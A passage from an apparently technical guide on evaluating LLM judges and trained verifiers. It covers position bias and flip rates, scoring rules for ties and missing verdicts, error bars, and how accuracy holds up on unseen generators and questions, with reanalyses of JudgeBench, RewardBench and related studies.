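3. Apply a rule, chosen in advance, to ties and to judgments without a readable verdict.
4. Combine the results, first within each domain and then overall.
5. Attach an error bar, and compare verifiers item by item.

### Consistent accuracy, and what a guesser would score

Some judges favour the first answer presented, and others favour the second. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias and allows a stricter measure, consistent accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. Tan and colleagues use a slightly more lenient rule that also counts a pair as right if the judge picks the correct answer in one order and calls a tie in the other. Two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

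A judge that guesses scores ½ × ½ = 25%, because it must pick the better answer in both orders to get a pair right. One that always picks the first answer scores 0%, because its choice changes when the answers are swapped. A reward model that outputs a number scores each answer separately, so the order makes no difference and random scores give 50%.

| How the judge chooses | One order | Both orders, JudgeBench's rule |
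|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Picks A, B or a tie with equal probability | 33% | 33% |
| Gives each answer a random but fixed score | 50% | 50% |

The judge in the third row scores higher than an ordinary guesser only because of the rule on ties. It is right twice with probability 1/9 and right once with one tie with probability 2/9, and the rule counts both outcomes as correct.

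A judge's chance level depends on how consistent it is. One that always picked the answer with more commas would get about 50% if commas had nothing to do with correctness. Comparing the number of pairs a judge gets right in both orders with the number it gets wrong in both is more informative, since the two should be about equal if the judge cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge that the company Skywork fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B clearly could tell them apart to some extent on JudgeBench. It got 187 of the 350 pairs right in both orders and 97 wrong in both, and was inconsistent on the other 66.

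### What this does to two of JudgeBench's findings

Tan and colleagues conclude that every fine-tuned judge except Skywork's two performs significantly below a random baseline of 50%. That baseline suits reward models but not pairwise judges, which would score about 25% by guessing. Of the eight judges in question, only PandaLM, at 13.14%, is clearly below 25%. It called a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments, and the team had to cut off the beginnings of long answers to fit its short context window. Two JudgeLM models, at 25.14% and 26.86%, did about as well as guessing. The other five scored between 34.86% and 40.29%, which is poor but better than guessing.

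Their second finding is that reward models generally beat judges. The five reward models scored between 59.43% and 64.29%, and Skywork's judges scored 53.43% (8B) and 57.43% (70B). But a pair on which a judge contradicts itself earns nothing, although one of its two verdicts was right. If there are no ties or missing verdicts, average accuracy over the two single orders is

$$a = c + \frac{f}{2}$$

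where $c$ is consistent accuracy and $f$ is the share of pairs on which the verdict flips. Skywork's 8B judge flipped on 18.86% of pairs, which gives 62.9%, against 62.3% for Skywork's reward model built on the same Llama. The 70B judge comes to 66.6%, above all five reward models. With 350 pairs, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

The same problem affects a comparison that matters more for trained verifiers. Tan and colleagues note that the 8B reward model scored 62.29%, against 40.86% for the Llama model it was built from, and they take this as a sign that a verifier trained from a weak model can judge a stronger one. But Llama had to be right in both answer orders, and the reward model did not. In a later experiment with a different prompt and a larger set of pairs, described below, the same Llama model changed its verdict on 40.3% of pairs when the answers were swapped,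 and its single-order accuracy works out at roughly 56 to 61%. Most of the 21-point gap may therefore come from the scoring rule.

Consistent accuracy is still worth reporting, because a judge that contradicts itself when the answers are swapped has failed. A developer who plans to ask the judge about each pair only once should also look at single-order accuracy, which measures performance in that setting.

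The choice of measure can also decide whether a small trained judge beats a large general-purpose model. In *JudgePanel*'s RewardBench results (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the general-purpose DeepSeek-R1-70B scored slightly higher than CompassJudger2, a trained 7-billion-parameter judge, in ordinary accuracy (89.87 against 89.15) but lower in consistent accuracy (85.86 against 88.94). With 2,985 pairs, only the gap in consistent accuracy is too large to be noise.

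### How often the order changes the verdict

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, measured how often four small open models changed their choice when the answers swapped places. They tested the models on 534 JudgeBench pairs and on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, an older benchmark of 80 chat questions. The JudgeBench pairs came from a pool of 620, which matches the combined total of the 350 GPT-4o pairs and the 270 pairs that Tan and colleagues built from Claude's answers.

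| Judge | Flip rate on JudgeBench | Flip rate on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

The smallest model flipped about as often as a guesser would. Size alone doesn't explain the other models' flip rates, since the 8B Qwen model flipped more often than the 4B one on JudgeBench. All four models flipped less often on MT-Bench, probably because its answers differ more obviously in quality. The models were also less accurate on the JudgeBench pairs where they flipped. In the original order, they picked the correct answer on 47 to 51% of those pairs, compared with 60 to 69% of the pairs where they were consistent.

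Large models can have the same problem. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs in one of its datasets. Guessing would produce contradictions on about 50%, so at least some of these probably reflect a preference for one position.

Mistral-7B, which Tan and colleagues tried as a judge with their plain prompt, is an extreme case. It picked the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments and scored 7.43%. Prometheus2-7b, a judge fine-tuned from it, scored 34.86%. Much of that improvement could come from picking the first answer less often, without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who reports that training raised consistent accuracy should therefore give the flip rate before and after training.

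A verdict can also flip when the answer order stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated identical judgments ten times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next token. One judge still gave mixed verdicts on about 21% of items, and another on about 7.5%. To separate this effect from that of order, a tester can repeat the original order on a sample of pairs. When Shaik and colleagues did this with 100 pairs, no verdict changed, whereas swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model. Papers use "flip rate" for both effects. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it means disagreement between repeated trials of the same pair.

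### Ties and missing verdicts

A program usually extracts the verdict by searching the judge's text for a fixed phrase. This fails if the judge writes something else or reaches its token limit first. One version of Prometheus 2 gave no usable verdict in 246 of its 700 JudgeBench judgments, with outputs such as "10/10" and "Neither A nor B".

Researchers handle these failures in different ways. The long-form benchmark counts them as wrong. Qian and colleagues exclude them. Shaik and colleagues kept a pair only if all four models gave a valid verdict in both orders, which removed 86 of the 620 pairs. For one of their prompts, Tan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 more tokens if a judge hadn't finished.

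Suppose a judge gives a readable verdict on 300 of 350 pairs and gets 210 of them right. Its accuracy is 70% if the tester drops the other 50 pairs. It falls to 60% if they count as wrong, and to about 67% if they are scored as coin flips. Dropping them gives the highest score, and it particularly helps a judge that runs out of tokens on hard problems. Counting them as wrong is the safer default, because anyone using the judge needs a verdict. But the tester should also report how many verdicts were missing, since a higher token limit may fix the problem without any retraining.

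A token limit can change which of two judges scores higher. With its verdicts complete, the judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, 0.9 points ahead of a larger, 235-billion-parameter model at 87.4. Under a 4,096-token limit its score fell to 83.7, which would have put it 3.7 points behind. The developers had already tried to prevent unreadable verdicts in training by giving them a reward of −8, lower than the reward for any readable verdict. They advise checking the completion rate at the same token limit that will apply when the judge supplies rewards.

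Scoring also requires a rule for ties. On RewardBench 2, where a judge can rate four answers separately, Malik and colleagues give partial credit when the right answer shares the top rating: 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. A judge that gives every answer the same rating therefore scores 25%, the same as random guessing. On JudgeBench, a judge that always calls a tie scores zero. Malik and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which asks for the best of the four answers, and reported the better result for each generative model. That may favour those models slightly, because taking the better of two noisy scores raises the average.

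### Verifiers that judge one answer at a time

For a verifier that accepts or rejects single answers, overall accuracy depends on how many of the answers are correct. If the generator is right 80% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 80% accurate. Testers should therefore report two numbers: the true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers accepted, and the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong answers rejected. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are correct, then

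$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{TNR}$$

A verifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60% has an accuracy of 84% on a generator that is right 80% of the time, and 72% on one that is right 40% of the time. Its two rates are the same in both cases, but a tester who looked only at accuracy might conclude that it had failed to transfer to the second generator. The two rates, together with the generator's accuracy, also determine the verifier gain.

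A verifier that accepts answers at random with probability $q$ has a true positive rate of $q$ and a true negative rate of $1-q$. Their average is 50% for any $q$, so 50% is a convenient chance level.

Missing verdicts can also distort these rates. If the verifier above gave no verdict on 10% of answers and the tester counted those as rejections, its true positive rate would fall from 90% to 81%, but its true negative rate would rise from 60% to 64%, making it seem better at catching mistakes. Counting a missing verdict as an error, whether the answer is right or wrong, avoids this.

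### Error bars for a single score

A benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from a much larger pool. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole pool:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a judge that scores 60% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 350) = 0.026, or 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about 55% to 65%. Here $n$ is 350, not 700, because two judgments of the same pair are not independent.

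Scores on JudgeBench's subsets are much less certain. Four of the five reward models scored exactly 50% on coding, or 21 of 42 pairs, with a standard error of 7.7 points. Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge subset from 154 pairs to 770 and retested six models. The ranking stayed the same, but individual scores moved by up to 4.3 points, about what the formula predicts.

The simple formula understates the standard error when several items share a question. Miller's correction adds the correlations within each group of related items, which made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. The correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations has five pairs for each set of answers. If a judge always got all five right or all five wrong, the true standard error would be √5, or about 2.2, times the one from the simple formula.

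RewardBench 2's overall score is an unweighted average of six domains, so the domain errors have to be combined:

$$SE_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6}\frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{n_d}}$$

The table shows the inputs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that averaged 79.5, and for Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had the highest score in Malik and colleagues' table, 84.1.

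| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro (standard error) | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Effect of one prompt on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75.5 (2.0) | 84.6 | 0.04 points |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 61.9 (3.8) | 66.3 | 0.10 points |
| Math | 183 | 89.8 (2.2) | 77.6 | 0.09 points |
| Safety | 450 | 88.1 (1.5) | 96.7 | 0.04 points |
| Focus | 495 | 80.5 (1.8) | 98.4 | 0.03 points |
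| Ties | 102 | 81.1 (3.9) | 81.2 | 0.16 points |

Gemini's average has a standard error of 1.1 points. This calculation treats Ties as plain accuracy, although the actual Ties score combines two criteria. Instruction following, Math and Ties together have 445 of the 1,865 prompts, or 24%, but they carry half the weight in the average and contribute nearly four fifths of its variance. One Ties question moves the average almost five times as much as one Focus question.

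Skywork's lead of 4.6 points is about three times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. But the reward model is 12 points behind in Math, so anyone who used the average to choose a verifier for mathematical answers would choose the wrong one.

### Comparing two verifiers on the same items

When two verifiers have judged the same pairs, the pairs on which both were right or both were wrong reveal nothing about which is better. Consider this invented result on 350 pairs:

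| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 149 | 61 |
| **A wrong** | 44 | 96 |

Verifier A scores 60.0% and B scores 55.1%, a gap of about five points. They disagree on 105 pairs, of which A wins 61 and B wins 44. The standard error of the gap is

$$SE_{A-B} = \frac{1}{350}\sqrt{105 - \frac{(61-44)^2}{350}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give 3.7 points. Even with the better method, the gap is only 1.7 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +11 points. If the verifiers were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten.

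The result also depends on how often the verifiers disagree. With 75 disagreements, the same gap would just pass the usual 5% threshold, because A would have been right on 46 of them and B on only 29. At the original rate of disagreement, a tester would need about 930 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference.

Most papers publish only total scores, so readers can't count the disagreements. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models: the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. In the example above, that would give 2.6 points instead of 2.9. If the rule holds for judges too, two scores near 60% on JudgeBench need to be about five points apart before the difference means much. On the original RewardBench, a score near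 86 has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 0.6 points by which Chen and colleagues' small judge trailed GPT-4o could easily be noise.

Testers can shrink the error bar without adding questions by sampling several judgments of each item and averaging the results. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of 11 points, a paired comparison can detect 8, and a paired comparison of averaged results can detect 2 to 4. Averaging removes only the noise from sampling, so the uncertainty from the limited set of questions remains.

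Miller advises against lowering the temperature to stabilise verdicts unless the judge will actually run at that setting, because it can change the score. Taking a majority vote over several samples has the same drawback, because a judge that votes may be more accurate than one that answers once.

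## Testing on unseen generators and unseen questions

To separate the effect of new questions from that of new generators, a tester splits the questions and the generators into two groups each before training. The verifier trains on one group of questions, answered by one group of generators, and the test covers all four combinations of question group and generator group. The generators write new answers even to the training questions, so the verifier can't succeed by remembering an answer from its training data.

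Singh and colleagues published enough raw accuracies to fill in such a table. This one is for Mistral-24B, an open model that they trained on weak generators' answers to maths problems, using direct preference optimisation to make it a pairwise judge. The figures are consistent accuracy, so guessing gives about 25%. Figures in brackets are for the same model before training.

| | Weak generators, as in training | Stronger generators, new to the judge |
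|---|---|---|
| Training questions, new answers | 76.6 (41.0) | 72.2 (37.7) |
| New questions | 68.6 (40.8) | 65.4 (38.0) |

The judge's score falls by 4.4 points when only the generators change, 8.0 when only the questions change, and 11.2 when both change. The unfamiliar generators account for less than half of the combined drop, but a tester who compared only the top left and bottom right cells might have attributed all of it to them.

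The two separate losses add up to 12.4 points, close to the 11.2 the judge lost when both the generators and the questions were new. With about 2,500 pairs in each cell, the difference is well within sampling error. If the score in the bottom right cell had been much lower than the sum predicts, the judge would have been handling new generators well mainly on questions whose answers it had already learned, which only a test with all four cells can show.

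An earlier test of this kind found that accuracy fell more with new answers than with new questions. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) took a reward model trained to score English summaries and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% with translated prompts, to 65.7% with translated summaries and to 64.4% with both. Translation is a much cruder change than a new generator, and the size of each loss depends on how much the tester changes the questions or the answers, so neither result can show that one kind of change is harder in general.

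Separate tests on unseen generators and unseen questions can also distinguish models that look equal on familiar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that direct preference optimisation produces, which use a policy's own probabilities as the score. Each kind won about half of the comparisons on held-out data from the training source, but the ordinary reward models won more than 90% on data from other sources. The ordinary models also did better when only the responses changed, with Llama 3 8B answering familiar prompts, and when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles.

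### Judges trained on weaker and stronger models' answers

Singh and colleagues wanted to know how long a trained judge stays useful as generators improve. They measured how often nine open models solved problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style maths questions. Four older or smaller models were right on 17 to 26% of attempts, and five newer or larger ones on 42 to 50%. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the same two groups scored 34 to 43% and 56 to 69%.

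Each generator answered every question 20 times. The researchers paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same generator, then kept only the questions that appeared in both the weak and strong test sets. Without this filter, the sets would contain different questions, because pairing drops the hardest questions for weak models, which never solve them, and the easiest for strong models, which never get them wrong.

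The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. The team trained each on 70,000 maths pairs using imitation, preference optimisation or both. GPT-4o wrote the example judgments. The team excluded each judge's base model from the generators used for its training data, since models may treat their own answers differently.

The study defines five measures. Here $A_g(J_t)$ is the accuracy of a judge trained on answers from group $t$ and tested on answers from group $g$. The groups are weak ($w$) and strong ($s$). The last two columns give the lowest and highest values, in percentage points, calculated from the raw accuracies in the paper's appendix.

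| Measure | Formula | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | $A_s(J_w) - A_w(J_w)$ | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | $A_s(J_s) - A_s(J_w)$ | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | $A_w(J_s) - A_w(J_w)$ | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | $A_w(J_s) - A_s(J_s)$ | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| QuestionGen | $A_{g,\text{new}}(J_g) - A_{g,\text{training}}(J_g)$ | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

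All but the last use new questions. These are the accuracies behind them for DeepScaleR:

| Judge | Recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| | Preference | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| | Both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
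| Ministral-8B | Imitation | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | Preference | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| | Both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | Imitation | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| | Preference | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| | Both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Every judge trained on weak answers was less accurate on strong ones, with no clear pattern by recipe or size. Retraining on strong answers helped in every case. With imitation it added at most 2 points, and with the other two recipes between 4.0 and 7.6. The largest gain belongs to Ministral-8B with the combined recipe. (The paper's text credits it to Mistral-24B with preference optimisation, but the raw accuracies give 4.4 points there.)

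Judges trained on answers from strong generators also did well on answers from weak ones. At worst they scored 3.3 points below a judge trained on the weak generators' answers, and in three of the nine cases they scored higher. A developer who can build only one training set should therefore collect answers from the stronger generators.

New questions lowered the accuracy of 17 of the 18 maths judges, by about 5 points on average. The largest loss was Mistral-24B's, from 81.3 to 71.1 with the combined recipe and strong answers. Singh and colleagues rightly conclude that current judges don't fully generalise to unseen questions, but most of the improvement from training did carry over, since Mistral-24B scored only 38.0 on those questions before training. The losses also probably reflect an advantage on the training questions, because a judge may have learned the right answers and need only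 look for them. A developer who tests a judge on training questions with new answers will therefore overstate how well it handles new questions.

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the team also tried continuing to train a weak-answer judge on strong answers. They report that this nearly removes the advantage of retraining for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, but the raw accuracies don't support this. On strong answers to new questions, the extra training moved Ministral-8B from 54.9 to 54.8 and Mistral-24B from 65.4 to 66.1, while the judges trained from scratch reached 59.2 and 69.7. FutureProof still improved, mainly because both judges got worse at weak answers. Testers should therefore report accuracy on weak answers and on strong answers, as well as the difference between them.

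The study covers only pairs in which one generator wrote both answers, so it doesn't test whether a judge can choose between two models' answers or decide whether a single answer is right. None of the judges was trained with reinforcement learning, and the MMLU-Pro results cover only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. The strong generators also came from model families the judges had already seen. The two Mistral judges were trained on weak answers from Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, and the corresponding strong answers came from newer versions of these models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3. The study therefore doesn't show how the judges would perform on a family missing from their training data.

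### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

A judge that does worse on answers from strong models has not necessarily learned something specific to weak ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found large losses of the same kind in verifiers with no special training. It tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each model answered 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each also acted as a verifier, judging answers from all 15 models one at a time. The generators wrote 64 answers to every problem, and the researchers selected eight for verification, half of them correct where possible.

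To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues calculated the true negative rate only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer from each generator per problem. They calculated the true positive rate in the same way on problems that every generator had solved at least once. Otherwise, a strong generator's wrong answers would come mostly from hard problems, while a weak generator's would come from problems of all difficulties.

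The true negative rate fell steeply as generators got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to maths problems but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all verifiers followed this pattern in all three domains. The true positive rate was already high and rose a little. The pattern also held for two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, for a 235-billion-parameter verifier, and for two other prompts.

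Weak models tend to make mistakes that are easy to spot. In one problem, two people each choose one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and gave a probability of 1 instead of 13/18. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer. A strong model is more likely to miss a case at the start and then reason consistently to a wrong result. Zhou and colleagues had another model check almost 99,000 wrong responses for contradictions, basic errors and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these in responses from stronger generators.

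Errors in the answer checker may add to the effect. Suppose the checker marks 1% of correct answers as wrong. If a generator is right 95% of the time, about 16% of its answers marked wrong are in fact right, and a good verifier will accept them. The share is below 1% for a generator that is right 40% of the time. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent errors in maths with several other programs and two language models, which should have removed most of these cases. Even without that precaution, a 1% error rate could explain only a small part of a fall from 68% to 17%.

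### Holding generator strength fixed

A drop in a verifier's accuracy on a new generator's answers is evidence of a failure to transfer only if the tester has ruled out that those answers are harder to judge. Qwen2.5-72B, which had no verifier training on either model's answers, rejects 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes but 17% of Qwen3-32B's. If a verifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers had the same rates, the gap alone would not show that it had learned Llama's habits and failed to transfer.

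The most direct way is to choose a new generator that solves about the same share of the same questions as the old one. If there isn't one, the tester can run the verifier's base model on both sets of answers and subtract its loss:

$$\text{transfer loss} = \big[A_{\text{old}}(J) - A_{\text{new}}(J)\big] - \big[A_{\text{old}}(J_0) - A_{\text{new}}(J_0)\big]$$

where $J$ is the trained verifier and $J_0$ the same model before training.

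Singh and colleagues also report raw accuracies for the untrained models, so this correction is possible for their results. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B scored 30.8, 33.8 and 40.8 on weak models' answers to new maths questions, and 27.8, 29.1 and 38.0 on strong models' answers, an average drop of 3.5 points. For the nine judges trained on weak models' answers, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points. Training on weak models' answers therefore raised accuracy by about 19 points on both weak and strong models' answers.

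The correction has a weakness here. Two of the untrained models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little room to fall, and part of the 19 points could come from fewer flipped verdicts. A second calculation avoids the untrained models by comparing each judge with its counterpart trained on the other group:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A_s(J_s)-A_s(J_w)\big)+\big(A_w(J_w)-A_w(J_s)\big)\Big]$$

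Both judges in each bracket are tested on the same answers, so the difficulty of those answers cancels out. Averaging over both brackets also cancels any general advantage of one training set. The remainder, $H$, is the benefit of training on the kind of generator that appears in the test. For Mistral-24B with the combined recipe, $H$ is (5.9 + 2.9) / 2 = 4.4 points. $H$ is positive for all nine maths judges, averaging 2.6 points, and for all six MMLU-Pro judges, averaging 1.0.

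So the judges became somewhat specialised in the generators they trained on, but lost a few points at most as a result. The advice to retrain on newer answers still holds, because retraining helps developers who need to judge strong answers, whatever the cause of the improvement.

### Harder questions, and verifiers that can't solve them

New questions need the same caution as new generators, because they may be harder than the old ones. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the training and test questions from the same collection. Their untrained models scored almost the same on both sets, so difficulty can't explain the losses on new questions. When a test moves from school maths to olympiad problems, difficulty could explain a drop in scores.

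Zhou and colleagues define a problem's difficulty as the average share of correct answers across their generators. Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers (the true positive rate) on easier problems. The share of wrong answers they rejected (the true negative rate) showed no clear trend with difficulty, except that it also rose on easier problems for the two long-reasoning models. If the true positive rate falls on new questions, a tester should therefore first check how difficult they are, whereas a fall in the true negative rate is more likely to come from the generator.

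Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one given, which explains why a problem's difficulty most affects how well they judge correct answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The bags end up the same with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. A 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the written checks in which it wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

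On multiple-choice questions, this habit can push a verifier below chance. If a verifier always gets a three-option question wrong, it will reject every correct answer. If wrong answers are equally likely to be either of the two wrong options, it will accept half of them because they match its own choice. Its true positive rate is then 0% and its true negative rate 50%, for an average of 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues saw scores below 50% on their hardest reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

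Across all problems, models that solved more of them were also better verifiers, in a nearly straight line. Within narrower bands of difficulty, the relationship changed:

| Share of attempts that solve the problem | How verification accuracy relates to the verifier's own ability |
|---|---|
| 10 to 30% | Almost flat; in maths it levels off at around 65% |
| 40 to 50% | Close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
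| 80 to 90% | Rises gradually, then steeply among models that solve about 90% or more |

On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their verification accuracy differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to skills other than problem solving, such as noticing subtle errors in someone else's solution.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested newer models on writing and checking proofs for the same 31 problems. Models that were better at writing proofs also tended to reject more of the invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78), but proof-writing ability correlated only weakly with an overall verification score (0.21). GPT-5.5 was among the best at both writing proofs and rejecting invalid ones, but it also rejected many valid proofs. Skill at solving may have helped less with recognising correct work because a proof has no short final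 answer to compare.

### When GPT-4o helped no more than a 7B verifier

Generator strength also affects how much any verifier can help. If a generator is right with probability $\pi$, the verifier gain over a pool of answers is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{TNR})} - \pi$$

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Take a generator that is right half the time and a verifier with a true positive rate of 85% and a true negative rate of 68%. About 73% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 23 points. If the generator is right 90% of the time and the rates are 95% and 17%, the gain is about 1 point. There were few errors to remove, and the verifier missed most of them.

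Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the verifier on 181 moderately easy maths problems and found that the gain was largest for weak to mid-strength generators. Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without a verifier, but by only 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

They then compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller verifier. GPT-4o's lead narrowed on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators. Both verifiers had gains of about 10 points or less in these cases, so the narrower lead doesn't mean the small verifier had become good. On the strongest generator's answers to the reasoning problems, both rejected fewer than half of the mistakes, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

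A finding that a small trained verifier matches a large model can therefore be true but uninformative. If the test uses a strong generator, or problems that are nearly all easy or nearly all hard, a 7-billion-parameter model not trained as a verifier might also have come close to the large model. Including such a model in the comparison would show whether the test can distinguish good verifiers from poor ones.

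### Tests on other model families

None of this shows what happens when the new generator belongs to a family that the verifier has never trained on. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests that family itself matters. Models with no verifier training often improved results more when verifying another family's solutions than their own family's. As models got stronger, they became better at verifying other families' solutions but worse at verifying their own. Replacing a Qwen generator with a Llama one may therefore change a Qwen-based verifier's score even if both generators are equally strong.

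Some 2026 papers report tests that resemble the missing experiment but measure something else. *HSRM* (2026) introduces a small verifier that reads a generator's internal activations instead of its text. Under the heading of cross-family generalisation, the paper reports that the method beat a text-based rival by 3.1 to 8.1 points on answers from three Llama models. But the researchers trained a new verifier for each Llama model, so the result shows that the method works on more than one model family, but doesn't show that a verifier trained on Qwen's answers can judge Llama's.

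*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested one trained generative verifier, which checks translations of ordinary sentences into formal logic, on unfamiliar material. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.961 on the kind of data it had trained on and between 0.642 and 0.964 on six datasets in other formal styles. Guessing gives 0.5. On all six datasets, the verifier beat two reward models that output a number.

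The paper presents this as generalisation across generators as well as styles. However, the wrong answers in the six datasets were altered versions of the reference translations, so they provide little evidence about the mistakes a new model would make. The generative verifier's average over the six datasets was 0.11 below its score on familiar data. The better of the two reward models dropped less, by 0.07, though it had scored only 0.756 on familiar data.

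*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closest to testing a true held-out family. It calibrated a judge's scores as probabilities of being correct, using answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations, whose four generators include no Qwen model. It then froze the calibration and used the judge to supply rewards while training Qwen3-1.7B. Across 25,600 answers, the judge reached an AUROC of 0.956. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below Qwen3-1.7B's true accuracy through all 100 training steps, so the model didn't find a kind of answer that the judge overrated.

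That is encouraging, particularly because the policy's answers kept changing during training. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model is a weak generator by current standards, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest its mistakes would be among the easiest to catch. The same judge could do much worse with a stronger policy from the same family.

A cleaner test could borrow its design from *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images. Every verifier in it judged the same wrong answers from all six generators, without knowing which model had written them. A statistical model then separated how lenient each verifier was from how convincing each generator's mistakes were. In simplified form:

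$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = a_V + b_G + c\,x$$

Here $a_V$ is the verifier's leniency and $b_G$ measures how easily verifiers accept the generator's mistakes. In the medical study, $x$ is 1 when a model judges its own answer and 0 otherwise. To test transfer, a researcher could instead set $x$ to 1 when the generator's family was missing from the verifier's training data. A clearly positive $c$ would mean that verifiers miss more errors from unfamiliar families than those generators' strength explains. The estimate needs at least two verifiers trained on different families. With only one, the researcher couldn't tell an unfamiliar generator from one whose mistakes are hard for every verifier to spot.

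## Testing whether a model judges its own answers differently

A model can judge its own answers more or less accurately than answers it didn't write, even without training as a verifier. A developer who plans to train it as a verifier on its own answers needs to measure this gap first, or they may wrongly attribute it to the training. In the experiments below, a model's own answers are those generated with the same weights, and the judges have no special training as verifiers.

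A model might accept its own wrong answer because it favours its own way of writing, or because it makes the same mistake again while checking. In the second case, it would probably accept that mistake from any other model too.

### JudgeBench with the generators swapped

Tan and colleagues tried GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges on both of their JudgeBench sets, the main one with GPT-4o's answers and the smaller one with Claude's. The figures are consistent accuracy:

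| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude's pairs |
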